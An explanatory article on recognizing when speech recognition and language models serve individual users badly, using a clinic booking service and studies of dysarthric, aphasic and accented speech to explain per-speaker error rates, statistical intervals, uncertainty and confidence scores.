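# Recognizing when an individual user falls outside a model's competence

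## What it means for a model to be unreliable for one person

Systems that transcribe speech, score tests or answer questions usually come with an average error rate. That average can be low even when the system fails repeatedly for one person, such as a child, a second-language writer or someone whose speech has changed through illness. Recognizing that a user falls outside a model's competence means detecting during use that its outputs are unreliable for that person, early enough to offer them something better. The methods for doing this come from speech recognition, educational testing and the statistics of uncertainty.

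### A booking service and two callers

A clinic might take bookings by telephone without a receptionist. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the call into text, a language model picks out the date and time, and a program changes the calendar. A typical caller says, "Please move my appointment to the fifteenth at nine thirty." The software gets all ten words right, and the call is over in half a minute.

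Another caller says the same ten words with dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, ALS or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) lists the usual signs as imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, odd stress and rhythm, and a varying speaking rate. The recognizer returns "Please move my appointment to the fifth at five thirty." The program books that slot and confirms the change in a synthetic voice.

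This caller is an atypical user, a person whose speech, writing or way of interacting differs from most of what the model was trained on. The model failed for this caller, though being atypical does not by itself mean that a model will fail. The case is plausible. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for telephone agents, opens with a customer whose authentication fails because the agent mishears their name, and it warns that people with speech impediments may be systematically underserved.

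The usual measure of such errors is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recognizer substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words spoken. Two errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 20%. If the recognizer had returned "Please move the appointment to the fifteenth at nine thirty please," with one substitution and one insertion, the WER would also be 20%, but the booking would be correct.

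### Competence is relative to a task

A useful definition therefore has to start from the task. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, call a model competent on an input *x* when

P(E < δ | x) > ε

where E is the error on that input, δ is the tolerance the user of the model sets, and ε is the probability the user demands of staying within it. For the clinic, E can be 0 when date and time are both right and 1 otherwise, with δ anywhere between the two and ε at 0.95.

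Their definition covers a single input. For a person, the corresponding measure is r, the average probability of an unacceptable error over the requests that person makes. The person is outside the model's competence when r exceeds a stated tolerable level, which for the clinic might be one wrong booking in 20, or 5%. If 6 of the 20 requests from the caller with dysarthria ended in a wrong booking, the observed rate is 30%. Twenty requests is a small sample, but a caller whose true rate was 5% would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting six or more wrong bookings.

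Whether a recognizer is reliable for a caller depends on the task and the recognizer as well as the caller. A recognizer that fails on one task may do perfectly well when the same person answers a yes-or-no question, and a different recognizer may handle the original task. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, recorded one speaker and ran the audio through eleven dictation systems. On speech in a quiet room, Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had nearly the same word error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages from the same speaker, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%.

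WER is a poor choice for E in most tasks. Mansoor and colleagues point out that on a dictation of eleven sentences, a WER of 9% could mean scattered wrong words or one whole sentence missing. Many errors are also harmless. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) classified 53 to 68% of the remaining recognition error as leaving the meaning intact. That estimate relies on the distance between numerical representations of whole sentences, which could easily treat a swapped date as a small change. *SMART* (2026) argues for locating the individual errors that alter the intended meaning, which is closer to what a clinic needs because nearly all the risk in a booking comes from two or three words.

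### Unusual input, wrong output, badly served user

An unusual input, a wrong output and a user who is badly served overall are separate problems, and it is easy to mistake a detector for one as a detector for another. A caller who speaks through a text-to-speech device may sound like almost nobody in the training recordings and still be transcribed word for word. A typical caller on a bad line can have "nine" transcribed as "five". Neither caller is badly served overall, so neither needs a different service.

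Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how different the first two questions can be. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate the two animals. In one demonstration, they trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training data. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned features that separate them. A recognizer trained on typical speech could likewise map slurred words onto features that look ordinary.

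Models make errors more often on unusual inputs. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) measured atypicality, meaning how poorly the training data represent an input, for image and text classifiers. Among predictions with the same stated confidence, those on atypical inputs were less accurate. Atypicality is therefore a reason to check an output more carefully, but not proof that the output is wrong.

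Whether a model is unreliable for one person depends on how often it fails them over repeated use. Suppose errors occur independently, in 2% of calls for a typical caller and 30% for the caller with dysarthria. Over ten calls, the typical caller has an 18% chance of at least one wrong booking, and the caller with dysarthria has a 97% chance. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes how people learn from repeated failure to avoid certain words or adopt less natural speech, and how some end up excluded from the service altogether. A system that examines each call separately can miss this pattern and treat each error as an isolated mishap.

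### Three kinds of failure

A visible failure leaves no usable output. The recognizer times out, returns an empty transcript or declines the request. In a user study of Voice Control, an existing speech interface, *VoiceAlign* (2026) traced 33% of failed commands to timeouts. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested commercial recognizers on people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and found that Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during their long pauses. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) added clinical descriptions of the speaker to the instructions for ten models. One, Gemma-4-12B, then refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings because it treated the words in them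 as a command.

A program can detect complete failures mostly by counting timeouts, empty transcripts and refusals, without knowing what the caller said. Partial loss is harder to detect. When Mansoor and colleagues placed a filter in front of the open speech recognizer Whisper to drop any audio it classed as silence, the word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The remaining speech can read like a complete, short message, so the check has to compare the length of the original recording with the number of words in the transcript.

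In a silent failure, the output is fluent but wrong, like the booking for the fifth, and no timeout or error code marks it. The wrong words may be a mishearing or have no source in the audio at all. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented text in 1.4% of 13,140 recorded segments from people with and without aphasia, transcribed by the 2023 version of Whisper. It was more common where the speaker paused for long stretches. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper got most of that right, then added text about a mixing bowl and softened butter. Two substitutions and nine inserted words against six spoken ones give a WER of 183%, which can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. To find candidates for manual review, the researchers ran the same audio twice, since invented sentences usually changed between runs while real ones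 stayed the same. This method would miss a mishearing that was the same in every run, such as "five" for "nine".

The clinic may not be able to rely on callers to notice when the agent has failed. In the simulated calls to a utility company in *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), the caller considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) had failed a check of what the agent had actually said and done. The callers were voice models, and the authors work for the company whose platform ran the simulation, so the figure may not carry over to people. But people surely face the same problem, because a caller who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot see the ledger.

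Another failure is shifted judgment, in which the system records a person's words correctly but misjudges them. Suppose the clinic's software also ranks callers by urgency, and one of them says, "I think it might be, sort of, a pain in my chest." The software could transcribe this perfectly and still rank the caller lower because of the hedging. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested something close to this with job interviews. They had seven language models grade pairs of answers with the same content, one plain and one with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", on a five-point rubric. The plain answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about a fifth lower.

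A model may give someone less helpful answers because of their voice alone. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to put identical questions to three speech models in six English accents. Two of the models transcribed every accent about equally well. Yet human raters, who did not know which accent each answer was responding to, found the replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to mainstream US English. The study used only two voices per accent, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker.

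Checking the transcript reveals no problem in these cases, and a second run may well return the same low score. Detecting the problem requires holding content fixed while varying the style, as both studies did, or having a human grade with the same rubric. The choice of grader also matters. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues gave a language model the same kind of best-and-worst comparison, its results leaned the same way as the human raters' but showed no significant difference between accents.

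### Two sources of uncertainty

A system may be unsure of an output because the input is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training included too few similar inputs (epistemic uncertainty). If static on a phone line has erased the difference between "nine" and "five", no amount of training will recover it, but another measurement might. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional measurements reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though it is often described as irreducible. On the telephone, the additional measurement can be a simple question, such as "morning or afternoon?"

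A caller with dysarthria may be perfectly clear to family but sound unlike the speech the recognizer was trained on. Asking the caller to repeat the date then produces the same sounds and probably the same mistake. Training on similar speakers helps. Moure and colleagues fine-tuned one model on dysarthric speech and roughly halved its word error rate on speakers it had not trained on. They conclude that the errors came from missing data rather than a fundamental limit of the model.

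More data reduces a model's uncertainty about a case only if the data is informative about that case. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data removes, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the field's measure of it. Suppose J is the result of a hidden fair coin flip. All training examples come from region 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to J, and the model must predict a label in region 1, where the label equals J. The uncertainty about that label stays at log 2, or one bit, however many examples from region 0 the model sees, but a single example from region 1 removes it.

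If region 0 represents typical callers and region 1 represents the caller with dysarthria, the construction describes a company that keeps adding recordings of typical callers. This is an extreme case, since real speech from the two groups overlaps. Young also considers a mixture in which a share η of the examples comes from region 1, and finds that the data barely help until *n* reaches the order of 1/η. If one recording in 100,000 is relevant, a collection of 10,000 barely improves the model.

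*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself contradictory. A booking service can still treat the split as a practical question of whether another try by the same caller would help. Sometimes it would help only partly, because slurring can make two words hard to tell apart for any listener, including the caller's family.

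### Measures of reliability

Most systems attach a confidence to each output, a number meant to be the probability that the output is right. Operators usually act on this number through selective prediction, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong. Several other quantities describe how good the confidence is and what happens when operators act on it.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the booking service |
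|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A number attached to one output to say how likely it is to be right | The recognizer returns "fifteenth" with 0.90 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs | Of 100 dates marked 0.90, 90 are right; if only 60 were, the system would be overconfident by 30 points |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | How well confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | 4 right and 5 wrong bookings form 20 pairs; the right one has the higher confidence in 17, so AUROC is 0.85 |
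| Coverage | The share of cases in which the operator uses the model's output | The service completes 80 of 100 requests itself and passes on 20: 80% |
| Selective risk | The error rate among the outputs used | 4 of those 80 bookings are wrong: 5% |

A model's confidence can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between correct and incorrect outputs. If a recognizer assigns 0.90 confidence to every output and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the bookings it got wrong.

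Coverage can be high in practice. *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter for an automated speaking test that let through 1,698 of 1,775 scorable responses, a coverage of about 96%. The other 77 received a flag, which marks an output or a user as needing different handling. On that test, flagged responses received no score.

All of these numbers can be good overall while the system serves one caller badly. Suppose that 70 of the clinic's 80 completed bookings come from typical callers, with 1 wrong, and 10 come from callers with dysarthria, with 3 wrong. Selective risk is 5% overall, exactly the rate the clinic said it would tolerate, but it is 1.4% for typical callers and 30% for callers with dysarthria. The four wrong bookings are unflagged errors, outputs that the system passed as reliable, and three of them affect callers with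 dysarthria, who made only an eighth of the bookings.

### The order of work

The clinic would first define failure by deciding which mistakes count and how many are tolerable. It would then collect signals from each call, such as confidence, atypicality, timeouts and corrections by the caller. It would judge the user on several calls, because one bad call is weak evidence. Next it would set a threshold, knowing that a lower one means fewer wrong bookings but more needless transfers. It would route callers above the threshold, which means sending them to an alternative, perhaps a receptionist, a recognizer trained on dysarthric speech or a keypad menu. Finally, it would audit real outcomes for each person and group to find the callers the system still misses and the ones it transferred unnecessarily.

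## Finding which users a model serves badly

The clinic's overall error rate of 5% hid a rate of 30% among callers with dysarthria. To find such callers, someone has to compare what the software returned with what each person said. Doing this for every call would take too much work, but a sample shows which callers the model serves badly, and the operator can later use the same sample to test warning signs that are easier to check.

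### Error rates for individuals

Each recording needs a reference answer, which might be a correct transcript or, at the clinic, the booking the caller wanted. Either the speaker reads prepared sentences aloud, or a listener transcribes real calls. Prepared sentences cost less but tend to make the recognizer look more accurate than it is. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues found that even some of the latest recognizers had word error rates 10 percentage points higher on certain accents than on standard ones when people read simple sentences, and 20 points higher when they spoke freely. With severe dysarthria the listener may mishear too, so the caller or a relative should check the transcript.

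A program then aligns the two texts with the fewest possible edits and counts the errors. Formatting differences have to be removed first. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Ali Alsayegh and Tariq Masood converted both texts to one style, so that writing "93" where the reference had "ninety-three" did not count as an error.

The method of averaging can greatly change a person's word error rate (WER). One can divide all of the person's errors by all of their words, or compute a WER for each utterance and average those. Alsayegh and Masood averaged over utterances and capped each WER at 100%, because one of their models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, once got stuck in a loop and returned about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. The four speakers with severe dysarthria produced only about 2,160 words between them, so that one output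 would have added about 185 percentage points to their error rate if errors had been pooled without a cap. However, the cap gives a transcript with thousands of invented words the same score as one that gets four words out of four wrong, so anyone who uses it should also record how long each transcript is relative to the speech.

To describe a group, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging within each speaker before averaging across speakers:

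M(G) = (1/|G|) Σ<sub>S∈G</sub> [ (1/|U<sub>S</sub>|) Σ<sub>u∈U<sub>S</sub></sub> WER(u) ]

Here G is the group, S is a speaker in it and U<sub>S</sub> is that speaker's utterances. The bracket calculates each speaker's error rate separately, so that the people who talked most don't dominate the result. These individual rates are the useful part of the formula for finding badly served users. Alsayegh and Masood publish them for eight speakers with dysarthria from the TORGO research collection. The table gives the rates for three of the eight services they tested.

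| Speaker | Severity | Utterances | AssemblyAI | Whisper | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F04 | Mild | 100 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| M03 | Mild | 95 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| F03 | Moderate | 138 | 10.5% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| M05 | Moderate | 115 | 27.5% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| M02 | Severe | 91 | 36.3% | 41.0% | 47.7% |
| M01 | Severe | 89 | 56.1% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| F01 | Severe | 20 | 48.1% | 53.8% | 61.8% |
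| M04 | Severe | 84 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 75.4% |

GPT-4o's average word error rate is 35% over the eight speakers and 30% over all 732 utterances. Nobody in the table has a rate near either figure. A more useful report would give the range (0.9% to 75.4%) and the number of people above a stated tolerance. If a dictation service could tolerate a rate of 20%, five of these eight people would be outside GPT-4o's competence.

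The table also excludes utterances of fewer than three words. Alsayegh and Masood dropped these, along with items that lacked a usable transcript, which reduced the number of recordings from 3,154 to 732. The short utterances included "yes", "no" and "stop", the words a telephone menu depends on, so a clinic with such a menu would have to test them separately.

### How much speech is enough

Speaker F01 has a measured error rate of 61.8% with GPT-4o, from 20 utterances averaging 9.2 words, or 184 words in all. The simplest way to put an interval around that figure treats every word as a separate coin toss. The standard error is then

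√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.618 × 0.382/184) ≈ 0.036

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 55% to 69%.

That interval is too narrow because word errors cluster. When F01 said "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o returned "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. All four words are wrong, but this is closer to one mistake than four, because switching languages made every word wrong. Even when the output stays in English, one misrecognized word can cause errors in the words around it, since recognizers choose words partly by context.

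If F01's word errors were independent, the error rates of nine-word utterances would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, but the published figure is 35.7. The square of the ratio between the two is the design effect, which here is about 5, so F01's 184 words carry roughly as much information as 37 independent ones. The usual formula for the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of words per utterance and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same utterance. It gives a ρ of about 0.48.

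The remedy is to treat each utterance as the unit. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the utterance error rates divided by the square root of the number of utterances, or 35.7/√20 ≈ 8.0 points. With only 20 utterances, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09, and the interval runs from 45% to 79%. The same calculation for two speakers with moderate dysarthria shows when the choice of unit matters.

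| Speaker | Words | WER with GPT-4o | Interval treating words as independent | Interval from utterances | Against a 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 | 184 | 62% | 55–69% | 45–79% | Above |
| M05 | 840 | 24% | 21–27% | 19–30% | Undecided |
| F03 | 1,007 | 12% | 10–14% | 8–16% | Below |

For M05, the naive interval would have justified moving the speaker to another service, and the wider one does not.

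The amount of speech needed therefore depends mostly on how far a person's error rate is from the tolerance. If F01's mean and spread held steady, six utterances (about 55 words) would put the whole interval above 20%. F03 would need about 42 utterances (300 words) to show that the recognizer is good enough. M05 would need nearly 190 utterances (around 1,400 words). Estimating F01's rate to within 5 points would take about 1,800 words, compared with 360 under the naive formula, but a decision about F01 doesn't require that precision.

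Six utterances are probably too few, because the calculation assumes that averages of utterance error rates follow a bell curve, and with severe dysarthria the individual rates cluster at 0% and 100%. The bootstrap, which Mansoor and colleagues used for their dictation tests, doesn't assume a bell curve. A program draws a new set of clips at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and computes the error rate. It does this 2,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If the original set has only a handful of clips, the bootstrap still can't make up for the variety they lack.

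Utterances may also resemble each other, for example because a caller is tired all afternoon or has a bad line for a whole call. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, accounted for this by resampling whole blocks of related utterances. They simulated two recognizers whose true error rates differed by half a percentage point, on 3,000 utterances. With blocks of 30 utterances and a correlation of 0.2 in the random draws that generated the errors, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true difference only 54% of the time, compared with 95% for the block version. On real meeting recordings, resampling by block made the interval about twice as wide.

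Their blocks were speakers or conversations because they wanted to compare systems across many people. For a single person, the natural block is a session. Five sessions of 20 utterances on different days will usually be more informative about someone than 100 utterances in one sitting. For people with a condition such as Parkinson's disease or ALS, the measurement will also go out of date.

The same caution applies to choosing a recognizer for one person. In the table of eight speakers, Whisper looks best for M01 and AssemblyAI for M02, but a difference of 5 to 7 points on about 90 utterances could be luck. Mansoor and colleagues resample the same clips for both systems, which removes variation caused by some sentences being harder than others. They also correct for the number of comparisons, since an operator who tries eight recognizers on every user will find some that look best only by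 chance.

### Dysarthric speech

Alsayegh and Masood ran their tests on 17 and 18 September 2025. Four of the eight services were conventional recognizers and four were multimodal language models, which take in audio directly and can do much more than transcribe it. None had any training on the individual speakers. The results by severity were:

| Severity | Speakers | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
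| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The language models did no better on severe dysarthria, even though they can use context to guess unclear words. The best of them, GPT-4o, made errors on 60% of words, compared with 52% for AssemblyAI.

A model can serve some atypical users well, such as people with mild dysarthria. Most services performed nearly as well on both of these speakers as on typical speech, so any rule that sent everyone with a diagnosis to a receptionist would have transferred them unnecessarily. The recordings came from head-mounted microphones, though, so error rates over a telephone may be higher. The severity labels came from the makers of the collection rather than from a standard clinical test.

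Transcription accuracy for severe dysarthria varied widely between utterances. Across the eight services, about 10% of severe utterances were transcribed perfectly and 28% hit the 100% cap on error rate. A quick trial can therefore mislead, because a recognizer can get a caller's first sentence right and the next one completely wrong.

Transcripts of these recordings with a high WER had also usually lost the speaker's meaning. Alsayegh and Masood used numerical representations of the text to score how close each transcript came to the reference in meaning. Of 1,857 outputs with a WER of 50% or more, only 23 scored at least 70 out of 100. WER is a poor guide to harm when the errors are few and scattered, as the booking for the wrong date showed, but it seems adequate at 50% or more.

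Some of the error came from how the researchers prompted the models. With no instruction, GPT-4o answered 38 of the 284 severe utterances in a language other than English, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so 54 times. A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word cut this to at most 11 and lowered GPT-4o's error rate on severe speech from 60% to about 54%. Instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on moderate speech, and the longest raised its error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%. An operator therefore has to measure the error rate for each user on the exact configuration the service will run.

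The best-known case of invented text, Whisper's additions to transcripts of people with aphasia, dates from the 2023 model. Alsayegh and Masood tested a later version, Whisper large-v3, on severe dysarthria, and the median length of its transcripts was close to that of the reference. Routine padding would have raised that median noticeably, but inventions at the 2023 rate, about one segment in 70, would not have. Their speakers also had a different disorder and spoke short sentences, which probably contained fewer of the long pauses that went with invented text in aphasia. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about Whisper, but it doesn't show how large-v3 handles aphasia. The 4,019-word transcript shows that runaway output had not disappeared from the field by September 2025.

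### Accents, dialects and whether the gaps are closing

Studies of accent cover far more people than studies of dysarthria, and the average errors are mostly smaller. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, which Roll and Graham presented in August 2025, covers the most accents of these studies. They ran ten recognizers from three families on seven speech collections covering more than 300 varieties of English, and they conclude that the gap between native and second-language speakers widens as models improve.

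Whether larger Whisper models narrow the gap between native and second-language speakers depends on how one measures it. Roll and Graham's cleanest comparison uses the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph. The smallest model got 3.6% of words wrong for native speakers and 11.9% for second-language speakers, while the large model got 0.9% and 4.2% wrong. The relative gap grew from 231% to 367% because the native error rate, its denominator, had become so small. The absolute gap shrank from 8.3 points to 3.3, and second-language speakers got much more accurate transcripts. Roll and Graham base their conclusion on the relative gap, which is a reasonable measure of how fairly the benefits of progress have been shared, but the absolute error rate is what matters for deciding whether a particular person can use a system.

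An average of 4.2% also hides a lot of variation. On recordings of learners taking a Cambridge speaking assessment, the same large model got 13.9% of words wrong, and a compact model from NVIDIA got 38.8% wrong. Another NVIDIA model had an average error rate of around 10% for speakers whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, compared with 5.5% for speakers whose first language has stress accents, such as Spanish. Part of the difference between collections must come from the recordings and the task. In one crowdsourced collection, most of the models had nearly the same error rates for native and second-language speakers.

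Metzger and colleagues looked at change over time instead of model size. They tested 16 speech recognizers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared error rates for a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British English, and the accent with the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English in one set, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English in another. The gap shrank significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again with the last few releases.

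This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks. With 16 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. The models also came from eight organizations with different aims, and some of the gaps were measured on very few people. One collection had four speakers for each accent, and the only standard English in its unscripted part was a single recording by one of the authors.

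Metzger and colleagues' figures on setbacks are more useful to an operator. Moving from one of OpenAI's Whisper models to Meta's MMS, which is designed to cover many more languages, raised the error rate for one accent by 65 percentage points in one set. The error rate for standard accents rose much less. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to what developers test, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the models' technical reports considered accent diversity at all. A clinic that switches suppliers could see its average error rate fall while the service stops working for some callers, so it should repeat the measurement for individuals after every change of model.

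Native speakers of regional and ethnic dialects run into similar problems. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on 16 people from Washington State, who read single words inside the phrase "write ___ today". The average error rate across the four services was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The researchers ran the services in 2022, so the figures describe older software.

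Because everyone read the same kind of material, differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain much of the gap, so pronunciation is the likely cause. Scott and colleagues point to particular vowels, such as pronouncing "caught" and "cot" differently, but their counts don't support that very well. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's service made on African American speakers, 13 coincided with any of the three features they tabulate. The gap also varied by service. IBM's had a 21% error rate for both African American and white speakers.

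### Accurate transcripts and unequal answers

None of these measurements would detect a shift in a model's judgment. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech models for such shifts using real recordings and open-ended tasks. In recordings of 24 second-language speakers, accent changed the answers most when the models gave advice (an average bias score of 8.25) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models ranked similarly for accent sensitivity on a second collection with different speakers and sentences (a rank correlation of 0.76), which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the model rather than the particular speakers recorded.

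The low score for reviewing candidates offers limited reassurance, because even a small change in a candidate's rating can decide who gets an interview, whereas advice can vary in many harmless ways.

A user's accent can affect a model's answers even when the model can't identify the accent, so asking a model what it hears doesn't test whether a voice changes its answers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested three models, and raters found the models' replies to some cloned accents less helpful. When asked to identify the accents, the models were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and they answered "Mainstream US English" for 171 of 180 recordings.

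The inferior replies were polite but lacked substance. A language model acting as judge compared replies directly and rated 88% of pairs equally respectful. Replies with low helpfulness ratings had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those with high ratings. A user who receives a short, polite, generic answer has no way of knowing that someone else got a better one.

Mishearing may explain some of the differences in helpfulness between accents. The model LFM2-Audio had the largest gap, scoring 0.59 points higher on a five-point helpfulness scale for southern British voices than for Eastern European ones. When asked to transcribe, it had a word error rate (WER) of 15% for the British voices and 57% for the Eastern European ones, although it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-Omni, which had a WER below 9% for every accent, had a helpfulness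 gap of only 0.14 points.

Eastern European women's voices received the highest share of low-rated replies, at 41.7%, compared with 25.0% for southern British women's voices, but each figure comes from a single cloned voice.

Writing carries traces of dialect too. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), researchers at Dalhousie University found that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. These associations are a reason to check scores for bias, but an operator can't tell from them which writers received the wrong score.

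To find that out, an operator can adapt the method for speech by having people grade a sample of each writer's work without knowing who wrote it. The operator then subtracts the human score from the machine's score and keeps the sign, because errors that consistently lower a writer's scores do more harm than errors that cancel out. Suppose a program grades ten essays by one second-language writer an average of 0.6 points below the human graders, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 1.17 to 0.03 points too low, which barely excludes zero and so suggests a real bias against this writer. This method can't detect a bias that the human graders share with the program, because the difference will be zero even though the writer's grades are wrong.

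### From groups to individuals

Judging users by group would be much simpler than measuring each one, and group differences are often real. Herron and colleagues note that studies seem to agree that recognizers do worse with children. Findings for other groups conflict. Some studies find that recognizers do significantly worse with women than with men, while others find the reverse.

Herron and colleagues trace many of these contradictions to who happened to be in the sample. They imagine a test in which 1 in 20 men has Parkinson's disease but only 1 in 100 women does. The recognizer would appear biased against men, though much of the difference would come from a few men with a speech disorder. The usual remedy is to divide people more finely, by age, dialect and health as well as gender, but each division leaves fewer people in each group. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a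 gap of 10 percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group if individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. That figure uses the cut-off for a two-sided test; the one-sided test they describe would need about 28. Four speakers per group is far too few by either figure, and more recordings of the same people wouldn't make up for the shortage, because the differences between people would remain.

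Even a large and well-established gap between groups is little help in predicting how well a model serves one member. In their figures, average error rates are 10 points apart, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the worse-served group has a higher error rate than a randomly chosen person from the better-served group only 68% of the time. A clinic that used accent to decide which callers to send to a receptionist would transfer many people whose speech the software recognizes well and leave others with software that doesn't work for them.

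A diagnosis is more informative than an accent, but people who share a diagnosis, like people who share an accent, can still have very different error rates. M02 and M04 are both labeled "severe", yet their error rates averaged over all eight services were 49% and 78%. M02 might manage with a better recognizer and a confirmation step, while M04 almost certainly needs another way to communicate.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, defines individual fairness as giving similar speakers or utterances similar outcomes. This is different from serving each user well. A speech recognizer that fails two people with severe dysarthria equally badly would satisfy the definition, even though both are outside its competence.

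An operator looking for badly served users should start with those whose results are much worse than the rest, even though excluding them can be sound when studying groups. Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers with few speakers might exclude the extreme ones, since one person whose speech the recognizer transcribes much less accurately can distort the group's average.

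## Using the model's own confidence in a single output

The clinic can't measure a caller's error rate during a live call because it has no reference answers, but it may have the recognizer's confidence in each word. If the recognizer returns "fifth" with a confidence of 0.55, the booking service can ask the caller to confirm the date, whereas at 0.97 it can book the slot without asking. This protects the caller with dysarthria only if the recognizer tends to assign low confidence to the dates it gets wrong.

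### How systems produce a confidence score

Recognizers and language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score *z*, known as a logit, for every token *v* in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p<sub>v</sub> = exp(z<sub>v</sub>) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(z<sub>u</sub>)

The probability a model gives its chosen token can serve as its confidence in that token. A word may span several tokens or several short frames of audio, so the operator needs a rule for combining their probabilities. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) tried the mean, the minimum and the product in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*. The minimum drops when any part of the word is doubtful, whereas the mean can hide one bad frame among several good ones.

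Entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of only the winner. The normalized form that Hernandez and colleagues start from is

F(p) = 1 + (1/ln V) Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>v</sub> ln p<sub>v</sub>

where V is the size of the vocabulary. F is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when every token is equally likely. Because modern recognizers are often overconfident, they also use a variant, Tsallis entropy, with a parameter that the operator can tune.

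Suppose a recognizer has ten candidate words and gives "fifteenth" a probability of 0.6. If "fifth" has the other 0.4, the entropy-based confidence F is 0.71. If eight other words have 0.05 each instead, F is 0.35. F is therefore higher in the first case, even though two dates compete there and the clinic most needs to ask. The gap between the top two probabilities ranks the cases the other way, at 0.2 for the first and 0.55 for the second. F also depends on vocabulary size. With the 51,865 tokens of one version of Whisper, the split between "fifteenth" and "fifth" would give an F of 0.94, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

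These calculations take almost no extra computation once the model has run, but they need its probabilities. An operator who runs an open model has them, and many commercial recognizers return a ready-made score for each word. Commercial language models give more limited access. Burleigh (2026) notes in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that Anthropic's programming interface doesn't provide token probabilities and that OpenAI turns them off for its reasoning models.

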